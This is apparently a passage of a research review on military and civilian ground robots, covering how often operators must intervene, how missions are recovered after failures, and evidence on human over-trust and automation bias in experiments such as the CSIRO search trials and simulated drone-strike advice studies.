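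Cladera and colleagues also ran two longer demonstrations in an office park, each about 700 meters. The software drove 90 percent of the time in one and 93 percent in the other. In the first, the operator took over mainly because of moving buses and trucks, or puddles and potholes that the robot could not detect, and curbs also caused trouble.

During the same two runs, the operator gave the robot 21 and 19 instructions or updates, or about one every 100 seconds in the first run. Many of these redirected the robot after it had reported something, so they were interventions in the broad sense but not rescues. Counting them with the potholes would make a robot that communicates well with its operator seem to be failing.

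### RACER and the Army's combat vehicles

DARPA began its RACER program in 2021 to develop software that could drive any suitably equipped vehicle off-road at useful speeds, without GPS or a map of the route. In one experiment at Fort Irwin, California, twelve vehicles made more than 55 driverless runs of roughly 4 to 11 miles each, covering 246 miles in 24.6 hours, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *DARPA Conducts Third Test of Off-Road Unmanned Vehicle*. The program's manager, Stuart Young, reported higher speeds and less interaction with the vehicles during runs, but did not say how often that interaction occurred.

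The experiment was large by research standards but too small to measure reliability well. Even if nobody had intervened during the 24.6 hours, the result would have shown, at 95 percent confidence, only that the average time between interventions was longer than about 8 hours. Showing an average of at least 100 hours would take about 300 hours of driving without an intervention.

DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes the program's last trials with soldiers. In October 2025, an Army engineer brigade at Fort Hood, Texas, used a heavy RACER vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. In November, a cavalry regiment sent lighter vehicles on long-range reconnaissance during a mock battle at the National Training Center. DARPA states that its vehicles crossed complex terrain "without human intervention" in the fall tests, but it does not give the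 number of runs, the distances or the number of attempts that needed help. The trials show that the vehicles can drive unaided, but their success rate can't be calculated without those figures.

Army officials had been much less positive about the Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV), an armed UGV meant to lead an attack ahead of crewed vehicles. In November 2024 Major General Glenn Dean, who ran the Army's ground combat vehicle programs, called the available autonomy "not that great". He said poor technology means "a lot of interventions where the soldier has to step in" (Minadeo, 2024, *Army Robotic Combat Vehicle faces a challenge on two fronts*). Another official said of the Army's June 2024 assessment of off-road software that industry was "nowhere near where people think", according to the Congressional Research Service.

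Neither official gave a rate, but their comments deserve weight because program officials have little reason to criticize their own projects. The comments also don't contradict DARPA's account, since RACER's final trials came about a year after Dean's remarks, and a vehicle can complete a well-prepared demonstration while still needing frequent help in ordinary training.

Because the software was not ready, the Army had soldiers drive the robots by radio. Breaking Defense's *Army looks to limit early Robotic Combat Vehicle missions* (2024) describes a trial at Fort Irwin in which five soldiers followed two robots in one vehicle. One soldier drove the vehicle, and two operated each robot. In open country they had to stay within 1,000 to 2,000 meters of the robots to keep the link. Among trees or buildings that distance could shrink to 500 meters, close enough for enemy guns and missiles to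 hit the soldiers' vehicle. Carlson and Murphy had already listed short radio range as a common cause of failure in 2005.

In a July 2024 exercise, a platoon used two control vehicles to direct four robots and concluded that it needed a third, according to the U.S. Army's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units*.

Breaking Defense (2024) reported a well-known complaint about Army test vehicles, that they drop out of autonomous mode when they meet something unfamiliar. The report was about robotic trucks on highways in Saudi Arabia, not combat vehicles off-road. When a truck's radar or lidar detected a speed bump or a bridge ahead, the software treated it as an obstacle, and the truck stopped or handed control back to a human driver. Captain Nathan Amos, who led the work on transport vehicles for the Army's command in the region, blamed software bugs.

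These were false alarms, as when the robot stopped for tall grass in the trial by Jiao and colleagues. False alarms are safer than driving into a real obstacle, at least on a quiet road. But they cause delays and, as Parasuraman and Riley found with other automation, lead operators to stop using the software.

The Army has since arranged more testing. *2CR Tests Cutting Edge Robotic Tech During xTech|Edge* (Saldivar, 2026) describes soldiers of the 2nd Cavalry Regiment trying out several companies' ground robots in Germany in March 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* announced an evaluation for May 2026, partly to assess how reliable commercial driving software is, a question the Army evidently did not think the earlier trials had answered.

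### Mission counts from Ukraine

Ukraine uses ground robots on a far larger scale than any test program. Its forces used them in more than 7,000 missions in January 2026, mostly for logistics, according to Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov, quoted in Litnarovych's *Ukraine Sends Ground Robots on 7,000 Frontline Missions in a Single Month*. The total had passed 100,000 by August 20. Litnarovych's article does not report how many loads arrived, how many robots returned or what caused any losses.

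The number of missions doesn't measure how often they succeed. Of the 7,000 missions in January, about 350 failed if the success rate was 95 percent, and about 2,800 failed if it was 60 percent. The number of missions would also rise if robots became less reliable and units had to send two to deliver one load.

Success rates also depend on how success is defined. A robot that delivers its ammunition and hits a mine on the way home has completed the delivery, but the unit has lost the robot. If one robot in ten is lost on each mission, the average robot lasts ten missions, regardless of how many loads are delivered. A useful record would list missions started, loads delivered, robots returned and the cause of each loss. Without the causes, nobody can separate software failures from losses to drone strikes, which are little help in judging how far to rely on the software.

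Individual stories are even less informative. Forecast International's *How Ukraine's Ground Robots Are Rewriting the Rules of War* describes a robot that evacuated a wounded soldier, covering 36.5 kilometers in two hours and 13 minutes and hitting two anti-personnel mines without further injury to the soldier. It also describes an armed robot that helped hold a position for 45 days. Both stories reached the public because the missions went well, and a robot that got stuck early in its mission would not make the news.

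Even a low success rate might justify using the robots. Ukrainian officials say the main aim is to move frontline logistics from soldiers to machines, so the robots should be compared with people carrying the same loads under fire. Losing a robot on a third of its missions could be acceptable where losing a soldier on one mission in a hundred would not be. But a commander still needs to know the success rate to decide whether a position can depend on robots for its water.

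*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, roughly estimates that about 10 to 20 percent of aerial drone strikes reach their target under manual control, compared with about 70 to 80 percent with autonomous navigation. Units therefore need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The paper draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers. CSIS attributes the improvement to removing the need for constant manual control and stable communications, which makes strikes less vulnerable to jamming and unskilled piloting.

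The numbers are round, some of the people interviewed sell the technology, and "reach" includes hits within a reasonable radius of the target. Still, a fourfold difference is too large to dismiss as salesmanship. The difference does not carry over to ground robots, which have to deal with mud, ditches and fallen trees. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had barely begun to explore autonomous navigation on the ground, although the Lava and Achilles drives came later.

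### Whether complexity is the cause

Failure is common in all of these records that count it. Whether it rises with complexity depends on what "complexity" means, and the evidence is best for distance. With the long-range planner, the two longest routes in Texas averaged two interventions per run, and the five shorter ones averaged fewer than one. But interventions were less frequent per kilometer on the long routes, at one every 918 meters compared with one every 544 meters on the shorter ones. Long missions failed more in these trials because they covered more distance, as the simple formulas predict.

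Unfamiliar or difficult ground also affects how well robots perform, regardless of how many tasks the mission includes. The robot searching for the chemical spill had the same task each time, but it succeeded in anywhere from none to all of its attempts, depending on its map. Trees and buildings cut the RCV's radio range to a half or a quarter of its range in the open.

The evidence that more steps cause more failures is much weaker. None of these trials kept the route fixed while adding deliveries or pickups. Only one reports the number of planning steps for each mission, and in that trial no mission had fewer steps than the one that failed. That is too little data to show that extra steps are harmless. A casualty pickup or a stream crossing surely adds some risk, but planners have no measured figure for how much.

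Systems with more software mostly failed less often in the Texas trials, in the work of Jiao and colleagues and in Ukrainian drone strikes. The exception is the Pennsylvania robot, which failed when it lost contact with its language model because its more capable planner needed a network connection. A robot steered entirely by its onboard computer could have kept driving. Added autonomy can therefore remove the need for a radio link for steering but create a need for one for planning, which the operator may not know about until the signal drops.

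## How a person steps in and recovers a mission

To recover a mission, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out the cause, take control of the robot, correct the problem and hand control back to the software. A mistake at any step can cause the recovery to fail.

### Noticing the problem

To step in, an operator needs a sign of trouble and enough free attention to notice it, but some faults give no warning. For *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), Robinson, Williams and colleagues interviewed operators who each supervised several robots at a test site of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. One operator said that a motor fault triggered no alert, so they found out only when they got around to that robot and saw that it hadn't moved.

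Software can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about people who supervise automated industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) warned that automatic control can counteract the effects of a failure until they are too large to control. A ground robot with a slipping track might steer against the pull for an hour, with no sign of trouble on the operator's screen, and then slide into a ditch. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously.

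Alarms help, but people start to ignore automated reports if there are too many or if they are often false (Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin, 2026, *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction*). Even useful alerts can make people stop looking elsewhere. In a simulated air traffic control task (*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability*, 2025), participants used advanced automation and a simpler aid that highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict. They were worse at catching a failure of the advanced automation when the highlighting failed too. Similarly, an operator whose screen outlines obstacles may miss one that has no outline.

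### Working out the cause

A ground robot that stops moving may be stuck in mud, have a broken motor or have mistaken tall grass for a wall. More power might free it from shallow mud, but would dig it further into soft ground and do nothing for a broken motor. The camera picture may look the same in all these cases, so the operator also needs to know whether the wheels are turning and what the software has detected ahead.

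Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin give a similar example from nuclear gloveboxes, sealed cabinets where workers or robot arms handle radioactive material. If an arm drifts out of position because of noise in a motor, a small correction may be enough. If the motor has failed, someone may have to repair or replace the robot. Clouded windows and poor light make it hard to tell which has happened. Adding cameras does not solve this, so operators have to find a clearer angle during the job. The operator of a UGV with mud on its lens has the same difficulty, and turning the robot for a better view could get it stuck more firmly.

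One of the CSIRO operators said the communications link was often the reason a robot could not go somewhere, data did not come back or planning failed. An operator who wrongly blames the driving software may start steering by hand over the same bad link.

### Taking control and correcting the problem

The CSIRO operators mostly marked areas for the robots to explore first or gave them destinations, and let the software drive. Steering with a joystick was faster when the link was good, but one operator said it made it impossible to do anything else.

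The operator must also know what the machine is doing when taking over, which the Patriot operator in 2003 did not. A ground robot's operator might make the equivalent mistake by switching off the driving software while it is holding the vehicle on a slope.

Correcting a failure can be harder than the original task. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin illustrate the value of recovery with an example in which the original task and the correction each fail 5 percent of the time. The rates may be equal when the operator can simply repeat the task, but a robot that has slid into a ditch starts its second attempt from a much worse position than its first.

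### Handing control back

The software needs a record of what the operator changed. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that drops an object off a table, does not detect the drop, and keeps trying to find the object and pick it up. A person can fetch the object by remote control, but if the robot's plan still lists it as on the table, the robot will resume the wrong task.

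In Hasegawa and colleagues' system, the robot asked for help, and the operator fixed the problem by teleoperation and then reported in ordinary language what had changed. A large language model used the report to update the plan. In a case study in a mock-up of a home, two robots collecting trash made more progress with this system than with full autonomy. The system came close to continuous teleoperation for objects that were easy to pick up, but fell further behind for difficult ones such as crumpled paper.

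A supply robot could make a similar error on a larger scale. Suppose the operator steers it around a crater, but its next waypoint is still on the near side. Once the software takes over, the robot turns around and drives back toward the crater.

Where the operator returns control to the robot also matters. In one CSIRO mission in which the operator was not allowed to intervene, a robot got through a narrow gap and then stopped because the software generated no further task. The operator said afterward that the robot had needed someone to drive it through the gap and a little beyond, until it started generating tasks again.

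### Remote recovery and physical recovery

An operator can take all of these steps remotely if the robot can still move and communicate. Physical recovery means sending someone to tow the vehicle, clear its tracks or change a part, which exposes them to the danger the robot was supposed to face in their place.

Several failures in the CSIRO trials required physical recovery. When a four-legged robot fell over, the operators could not stand it up again remotely. Another robot got plastic fencing caught in its tracks. Staff were following every robot on foot, so they were close enough to help. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that recovery would not have been possible after similar errors elsewhere.

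Frequent physical recovery can cancel much of the benefit of using robots. Suppose each trip to carry supplies by hand sends two soldiers forward, and each recovery of a broken robot sends four. If one robot mission in four needs a recovery, the robots cut the number of soldiers sent forward by only half. If one in two does, the robots don't reduce that number at all. The unit can also abandon the robot, but it then loses the vehicle and possibly the load.

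Remote recovery has drawbacks too, because the robot stays in danger while the operator works on it. Radiation gradually damages a robot arm inside a glovebox, and enemy drones have more time to find a stranded UGV.

### The CSIRO and Monash experiment

Robinson and colleagues, from CSIRO and Monash University, ran the most direct comparison of robot teams with and without an operator in control. They modeled it on the Subterranean Challenge, a DARPA competition in which robots searched unfamiliar tunnels and caves for objects. CSIRO's team had tied for the top score in the 2021 final but placed second on the tie-break.

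The researchers first reviewed four one-hour runs in natural caves. Operators had steered the robots by hand for less than nine minutes in total, or 3.6 percent of the time. That suggested the robots might manage alone, so the researchers designed a controlled test.

The test was 12 missions of 30 minutes each at CSIRO's site in Brisbane. Two expert operators, each with about 100 hours of experience, took turns supervising three or four robots, some tracked and some four-legged. Each mission had 16 hidden objects, such as ropes, drills and a mannequin representing a survivor. A find counted if the report named the right kind of object and placed it within 5 meters of its true position. Each operator first ran a course with full control, then watched the robots search the same course but was not allowed to direct them.

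Teams with an operator in control found 90 of 96 objects, and teams without one found 81.

| Pair of missions | Found with operator control | Found without |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first pair | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second pair | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first pair | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second pair | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first pair | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second pair | 16 | 16 |

The last column adds up to 79 rather than 81, apparently because the published total includes two objects reported after time ran out. Seven of the 11 extra objects in the table came from a single pair of missions, on a course where an added obstacle created a narrow gap that held up the robots when nobody could help them. In the other five pairs, the robots scored 76 with an operator and 72 without one. An operator therefore helped a great deal on the one mission where the software got badly stuck, and little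 on most of the others.

Teams with an operator also covered about 11 percent more ground (17,714 square meters versus 15,937), and their robots drove farther (9.5 kilometers versus 8.3). The operators steered by hand for only about two minutes per mission. The robots spent 70 percent of the time driving themselves while following an operator's directions about where to go or what to do.

The better results took more work. Both operators rated the missions they controlled as significantly more demanding mentally and physically, with more time pressure and effort. They were also slower at the rest of their job. On average, they took 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection when they were in control and 1 minute 8 seconds when they weren't. Submitting it took another 1 minute 41 seconds, compared with 31 seconds.

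Operators often stepped in to save time, because the software drove more slowly than a person could and tended to search every corner before moving on to a promising new area. They also helped robots through narrow gaps and steered them away from rough ground. Some reasons had less to do with the robots. One operator mentioned "panic" as time ran short, and another admitted that a bad mood had made them more inclined to intervene.

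The experiment provides limited evidence about military missions because it was a civilian search at a familiar site, with nobody trying to destroy the robots. The researchers also placed radio nodes around the course beforehand because the robots could not decide by themselves where to drop them, so the test left out one of the harder parts of a real mission.

The operator-controlled mission always came first, so each operator already knew the course when the robots searched it alone. This familiarity may have made the detections easier to confirm and could explain part of the difference in reporting times.

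A person confirmed the robots' detections in both conditions, so neither tested full autonomy. Operators could also correct an object's position or identity when they had control, but the rules forbade this when the robots ran autonomously. One operator credited at least one point to such a correction, so not every extra object was due to better control of the robots.

The experiment cannot show whether an operator makes the robots safer, because there were only five emergency stops and they were split almost evenly, two with operator control and three without, in almost the same amount of robot time. Staff on the course were also ready to stop any robot about to damage itself or hurt someone. One operator said this made the job less stressful, but a soldier supervising a robot ten kilometers away would not have that help.

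### Losing track during a long quiet mission

Robinson and colleagues saw no sign that the CSIRO operators became complacent or lost interest, but those operators were experts kept busy on half-hour missions. Supervising a reliable robot for many hours is different. Even an operator who knows exactly how often the robot fails, and is right to leave it alone, may have to take over without knowing which fork it took or how long it has been losing speed. Over-trust makes this problem worse.

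According to Bainbridge, people who control a plant by hand build up a picture of its current state and what it is likely to do next. Some used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form this picture. Someone who has only been monitoring the automation doesn't have it and has no time to build it when a sudden failure occurs, so they must act on whatever the screen shows at that moment.

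Manual skill fades as well. Experienced plant operators move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly. Bainbridge argued that a skilled operator who only monitors can become an inexperienced one again. People usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. The Achilles brigade's route took 17 hours. Bainbridge suggested having operators briefly control the process by hand in each shift or practice on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, since they get the least practice at dealing with failures.

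Whether a person can step in successfully depends on how long the machine can safely wait. Bainbridge wrote that a person can handle the shutdown of an industrial plant if the process can wait several minutes, but failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response.

### Whether professionals have the same problem

*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper that reasons from experience in industry. Later researchers tested its concern in experiments. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarizes a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Onnasch, of 18 studies comparing different degrees of automation. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while it worked, but when it failed, people with more automation did worse and were less aware of the situation. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because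 taller trees fall harder.

The benefit was clearer than the harm. On a scale from −1 to 1, the degree of automation had an average correlation of 0.51 with routine performance and −0.34 with performance after people had to resume the task by hand, though individual studies of the latter varied widely. The harm seemed most likely once automation went beyond analyzing information and began to select actions. A ground robot, for example, would go from marking obstacles on a screen to choosing the route. One of the 18 studies, on routing uncrewed aircraft, conflicted with the lumberjack effect.

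Few of the studies involved professionals doing complex work. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested licensed nuclear power plant crews in a full simulator of their control room. With more automation, the crews handled failures no worse and were more aware of the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued, following Perrow, that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple laboratory tasks might not apply to complex ones.

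Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulator study had not properly tested the lumberjack effect. A valve in the plant failed, but the automation, a computerized guide to operating procedures, never did. The researchers measured awareness by asking crews how important different readings were, without checking whether they knew the current values. Eight crews may also have been too few to reveal a difference. The crews' own ratings of how well they stayed in touch with the process fit the effect.

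The objection about the valve matters most for robots. A flat tire on a robot whose driving software still works is like the failed valve, and good software might well help the operator deal with it. But if the software misjudges the depth of a ford, the automation itself has failed, and the nuclear study provides no evidence about that case. Wickens and colleagues consider the question open for complex, real work. Until someone tests professional robot operators after hours of uneventful driving, an army would be unwise to assume that training makes them immune.

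### When intervention does harm

An operator can also spoil a mission that was going well. One of the CSIRO operators recalled an earlier run in a cave when the team lost confidence in the software, took control and rolled the robots over, damaging the hardware. After watching the robots work alone in the experiment, the operators said they would intervene less. Robinson and colleagues also cite earlier research in which operators contributed to more than half of robot failures.

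In a simulation published in November 2026, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026, *Body and Soul*) measured both how often intervention rescued a task and how often it lost a success, although the supervisor was an AI model and not a person. They tested a system called RoboHarness-Zero on kitchen tasks. One AI model controlled a simulated robot arm, while a second, from OpenAI's GPT-6 family, checked its progress through camera images. If the robot stalled, the supervising model usually reworded the instruction first. After two failed physical attempts, such as missed grasps, the supervising model could briefly take over the arm.

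Supervision raised the number of successful runs from 115 to 141 out of 200. It rescued 37 runs that had failed without it, but 11 that had succeeded alone failed under supervision. Shen and colleagues could not prove that the interventions caused those 11 failures. All 11 also failed in a control test that only repeated the original instruction at intervals, so some may have been close to failing anyway.

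Individual interventions often did not lead to recovery, despite the overall improvement. In a separate set of runs with a weaker supervising model, the robot recovered from 11 of 35 failed skill attempts after an intervention, while 22 remained unfinished and two were unclear. With the stronger model, 20 of 35 first interventions that followed a recorded error led to success on the affected step.

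The failures resemble problems that human operators face. In three of the lost successes, a corrective grasp missed and the takeover tool then kept the gripper closed, so the robot could not try again. After five handovers, the model controlling the arm could not find or select the right object from where the supervisor had left the arm. In another case, the supervisor told the robot to fetch a spatula that it was already using to stir corn.

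These rates come from a simulated kitchen, so they can't be used to predict how often soldiers will rescue a UGV, but they give reason to doubt optimistic assumptions about rescue. Consider a 20-step mission in which the robot has a 98 percent chance of completing each step unaided. If 80 percent of failures ended in a rescue, the mission would succeed 92 percent of the time. If only 11 in 35 did (about 31 percent), it would succeed 76 percent of the time.

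Shen and colleagues also work out that supervision raises the overall success rate only if it rescues more missions than it spoils, which means (1 − b)s must be greater than b(1 − k). Here b is the share of missions that succeed without supervision, and k is the share of those that still succeed with it. Of the missions that would fail without supervision, s is the share that it rescues.

As a robot becomes more reliable, a supervisor can spoil fewer good missions before supervision stops helping. In the main test, the robot succeeded in 57.5 percent of missions alone, and supervision rescued 43.5 percent of its failures. The supervisor could have spoiled almost a third of the missions that would have succeeded before the overall success rate fell below the robot's own. If a robot succeeds 95 percent of the time alone and the rescue rate is the same, spoiling one good mission in 40 is enough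 to cancel the benefit.

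## How too much trust in a robot raises mission risk

An operator who trusts a robot too much may assign it a task it cannot do, or monitor it too loosely to catch a failure they could have corrected. Either mistake can cause the mission to fail.

### Sending a robot on a task beyond its ability

Suppose a robot has to cross a stream. It gets through the nearest ford 60 percent of the time, but its operator has only seen it on dry tracks and believes the figure is 95 percent. The robot could use a bridge farther away, but the longer drive carries a 10 percent chance of losing it to drones. Because the operator overestimates the robot's ability, they choose the ford over the bridge, which raises the chance of losing the robot from 10 percent to 40 percent.

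Too much trust in the robot's ability to cross the ford does harm only if it changes the operator's decision. If the robot actually got across 92 percent of the time and the operator believed it was 99 percent, the ford would still be the better choice. A small error can change the decision only when the two routes are nearly equal, so it causes few extra losses. It takes a large error to lose 30 extra robots in every 100.

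Close supervision does little to prevent this kind of loss. An operator watching the robot enter the stream will see the water rise, but by then the motor may have flooded, and nobody can fix that remotely.

### Watching a robot too little

An operator can also overrate a robot on a task that it usually does well, and stop looking out for the times when it doesn't. The chance of an uncaught failure on a mission is:

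failure rate × (1 − chance of noticing a failure)

If a robot fails on 10 percent of missions and its operator notices 90 percent of the failures, 1 percent of missions have an uncaught failure. If the unit then gets a robot that fails half as often, but the operator relaxes and notices only half of its failures, uncaught failures rise to 2.5 percent of missions.

| Robot | Failure rate | Failures noticed | Uncaught failures |
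|---|---|---|---|
| Old robot | 10% | 90% | 1% |
| Better robot, watched loosely | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Better robot, break-even point | 5% | 80% | 1% |
| Better robot, watched as closely as the old one | 5% | 90% | 0.5% |

The better robot lowers this risk only if the operator notices more than 80 percent of its failures. Because it fails half as often, the benefit disappears once the share of failures that the operator misses doubles, here from 10 to 20 percent. In the example, that share rose fivefold, to 50 percent.

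A robot that failed on less than 1 percent of missions would outperform the old one even with nobody watching. The risk comes from robots that work well enough for operators to stop paying attention but still fail often enough to need supervision. Hawley (2017), a US Army engineering psychologist who worked with the Patriot air defense system for more than 35 years, calls the range between manual control and fully reliable automation the "dangerous middle ground" in *Patriot Wars*.

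Operators also lose some missions after noticing a failure, because they cannot rescue every one. If they rescue 80 percent of the failures they notice, the old robot loses 2.8 percent of its missions and the loosely watched new one loses 3.0 percent. If they rescue fewer than about 77 percent, the new robot loses fewer missions even though half its failures go unnoticed, because noticing a failure helps less when the operator often cannot fix it. However, an uncaught failure often does more damage. If a robot stalls in view of its operator, the unit may lose one load, but a robot that takes the wrong fork unnoticed could deliver its ammunition to the enemy.

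The noticing rates in these examples are hypothetical, but research on other kinds of automation supports the idea that people check good automation less. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes flight simulator experiments in which people with very good but imperfect automation tended to make more mistakes. They missed problems the system did not flag, and they followed the system even when their training suggested the plane might be in danger.

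When an operator watches a robot less, over-trust is the cause only if they would have watched more closely had they known how often the robot really fails. They may instead know its failure rate exactly and decide that looking for drones is a better use of their attention. It is also hard for anyone to stay alert through hours in which nothing happens.

### How success builds too much trust

According to Horowitz and colleagues, people are often slow to believe information from a machine, but they become more willing to give up their own judgment once they think the machine works. The operator of a ground robot may come to trust it mostly because of successes on easy routes. Fifty good runs on a dry track are strong evidence that the robot can handle dry tracks, but almost no evidence that it can cross fords. An operator whose trust has poor resolution, in Lee and See's sense, will trust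 the robot to do both.

Operators who don't watch a robot closely can also overestimate its reliability. If a robot fails 5 percent of the time and its operator notices half the failures, the operator will see it fail only 2.5 percent of the time and may then watch it even less. Some of the missed failures will be discovered later, such as when a load never arrives, but nobody may ever learn that the robot nearly slid into a ditch.

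*The Development of Overtrust* (2021) studied the temptation to skip checking on a robot. Participants imagined going on holiday and leaving their cat at home with a feeding robot. They could call to check that the robot had fed the cat, but would then miss a jungle trip. The robot failed after several successful feedings, and the researchers classed anyone who had decided not to call as over-trusting.

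The choice is realistic, since checking on a robot usually means neglecting something else. But the outcome is a poor test of trust. Someone who skips one check on a robot that fails once in 10,000 feedings may have made a sensible decision and been unlucky. Likewise, losing a supply robot doesn't prove that its operator trusted it too much.

### Simulated operators and an unreliable robot

In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Kalluri (2026) ran five scenarios, each with five simulated humans working with five simulated robots. Trust ended highest, at 73 out of 100, in the scenario with the least reliable robots. Kalluri presents this as a warning that people can keep trusting a robot despite repeated failures.

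The result comes mostly from the starting values. The simulated humans in that scenario began with a trust of 70, compared with 20 in the scenario with the most reliable robots.

| Scenario | Robot reliability | Starting trust | Final trust | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73.2 | +3.2 |
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 58.6 | +8.6 |
| High workload | 70% | 50 | 61.4 | +11.4 |
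| Optimal | 82% | 50 | 62.6 | +12.6 |
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38.2 | +18.2 |

Trust grew least with the worst robots and most with the best ones. Other settings also differed between scenarios, so the table does not isolate the effect of reliability. Kalluri's separate tests did isolate it, and they found that trust was higher when robots were more reliable.

It is still odd that trust rose with robots that usually failed. The model made each failure count 1.5 times as much as a success, but it also let robots gain trust in other ways, such as by communicating. In the unreliable scenario, the total trust lost was only about 55 percent of the total gained. This result follows from the model's rules, so it is not evidence of how soldiers would react. By contrast, a 2021 meta-analysis of evidence from real people by Hancock and colleagues, which Kalluri used as a benchmark, found that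 a robot's performance was the strongest predictor of trust, with a correlation of 0.60.

### Following a robot that has already failed

People sometimes follow a robot that they have just seen fail. The best-known example is a 2016 experiment by Robinette and colleagues, described in Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* The researchers asked each of 42 volunteers, most of them college students, to follow a machine labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which for some volunteers first went into the wrong room and drove around in a circle twice.

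While the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot lit up and pointing toward an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked exit they had come in through. In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier.

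The remaining volunteers took part in smaller tests in which the robot failed more seriously. Some followed it even after an experimenter told them it was broken. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed it toward a dark room blocked by furniture.

The researchers suspect that time pressure led people to see the robot as an authority figure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. If this explanation is right, an operator who judges a robot sensibly in training may still too readily accept its choice of route when under shelling. A heavy workload can also increase reliance without increasing trust, as in research cited by Hobbs and colleagues.

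However, following a robot does not prove that a person trusts it. The 2025 review *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* cites a study in which participants followed a robot's instructions partly out of enthusiasm for taking part in an experiment. The volunteers at Georgia Tech may also have assumed that a university would not lead them into real danger, which a soldier deciding whether to let a robot continue toward a minefield cannot assume.

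### Advice on simulated drone strikes

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would change a serious decision on a robot's advice. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images, each shown for about two-thirds of a second and marked as containing enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which mark it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

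The robot's opinion was random. It disagreed with the participant half the time, whether or not the participant was right.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

People who changed their answers had been less sure of them. In the first experiment, their initial confidence averaged 49 percent, compared with 66 percent for those who kept their answers after a disagreement. In the second, participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Changing an answer was reasonable given that belief, but the belief was wrong.

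Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have worked out that the robot was faulty because it disagreed so often. That would have been difficult, because they had only 12 rounds and nobody told them the right answers. Even a robot that was right 90 percent of the time would disagree with a person who was right 72 percent of the time in about four of 12 rounds, and would disagree in at least six rounds about one time in six. The robot had also told participants that it could make mistakes, so such a general warning evidently does little, and an operator needs to know which tasks the robot gets wrong.

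A humanlike appearance made little difference. Participants changed their answers 67.9 percent of the time when a humanlike robot with gestures and facial expressions disagreed, and 65.1 percent of the time when a plain machine showed its answer in a text box. In the first experiment, it also made no difference whether the humanlike robot was in the room or on a screen. An army therefore will not avoid over-trust just by buying boxy robots on tracks.

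These results don't give a rate for military operators. The participants were not a military sample, and the researchers point out that the task was nothing like real target identification. A ground robot's operator can also usually check its advice against a camera image that stays on screen.

### Knowledge of AI and claims about testing

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for automation bias, which means relying on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation that they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendations were randomly correct or incorrect.

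People's willingness to switch their answers on the AI's advice rose and then fell as their knowledge and experience of AI increased. In the researchers' model, people with the least background switched 20 percent of the time, those with somewhat more switched at a peak rate of 25 percent, and those with the most switched 16 percent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognize its limits.

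A short introductory course might therefore make soldiers more inclined to over-trust a robot. But the study compared different people at one time rather than following them through training, so it cannot show that a course would have this effect. Switching was not always a mistake, since some of the advice was right. In the harder rounds, people switched to follow the AI's advice about 3.5 percentage points more often, which may have been sensible when they could see less of the aircraft.

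The researchers also described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still in testing. The more favorable description raised switching by nearly 2 percentage points, though it was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. A manufacturer's claims could raise an operator's trust in the same way.

A confident display can add to the pressure to trust a system, but people can resist it. In 1983 a Soviet early warning system falsely reported five American missile launches with the "highest" confidence, along with a siren and a flashing red screen. Horowitz and colleagues recount that the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and reported a malfunction.

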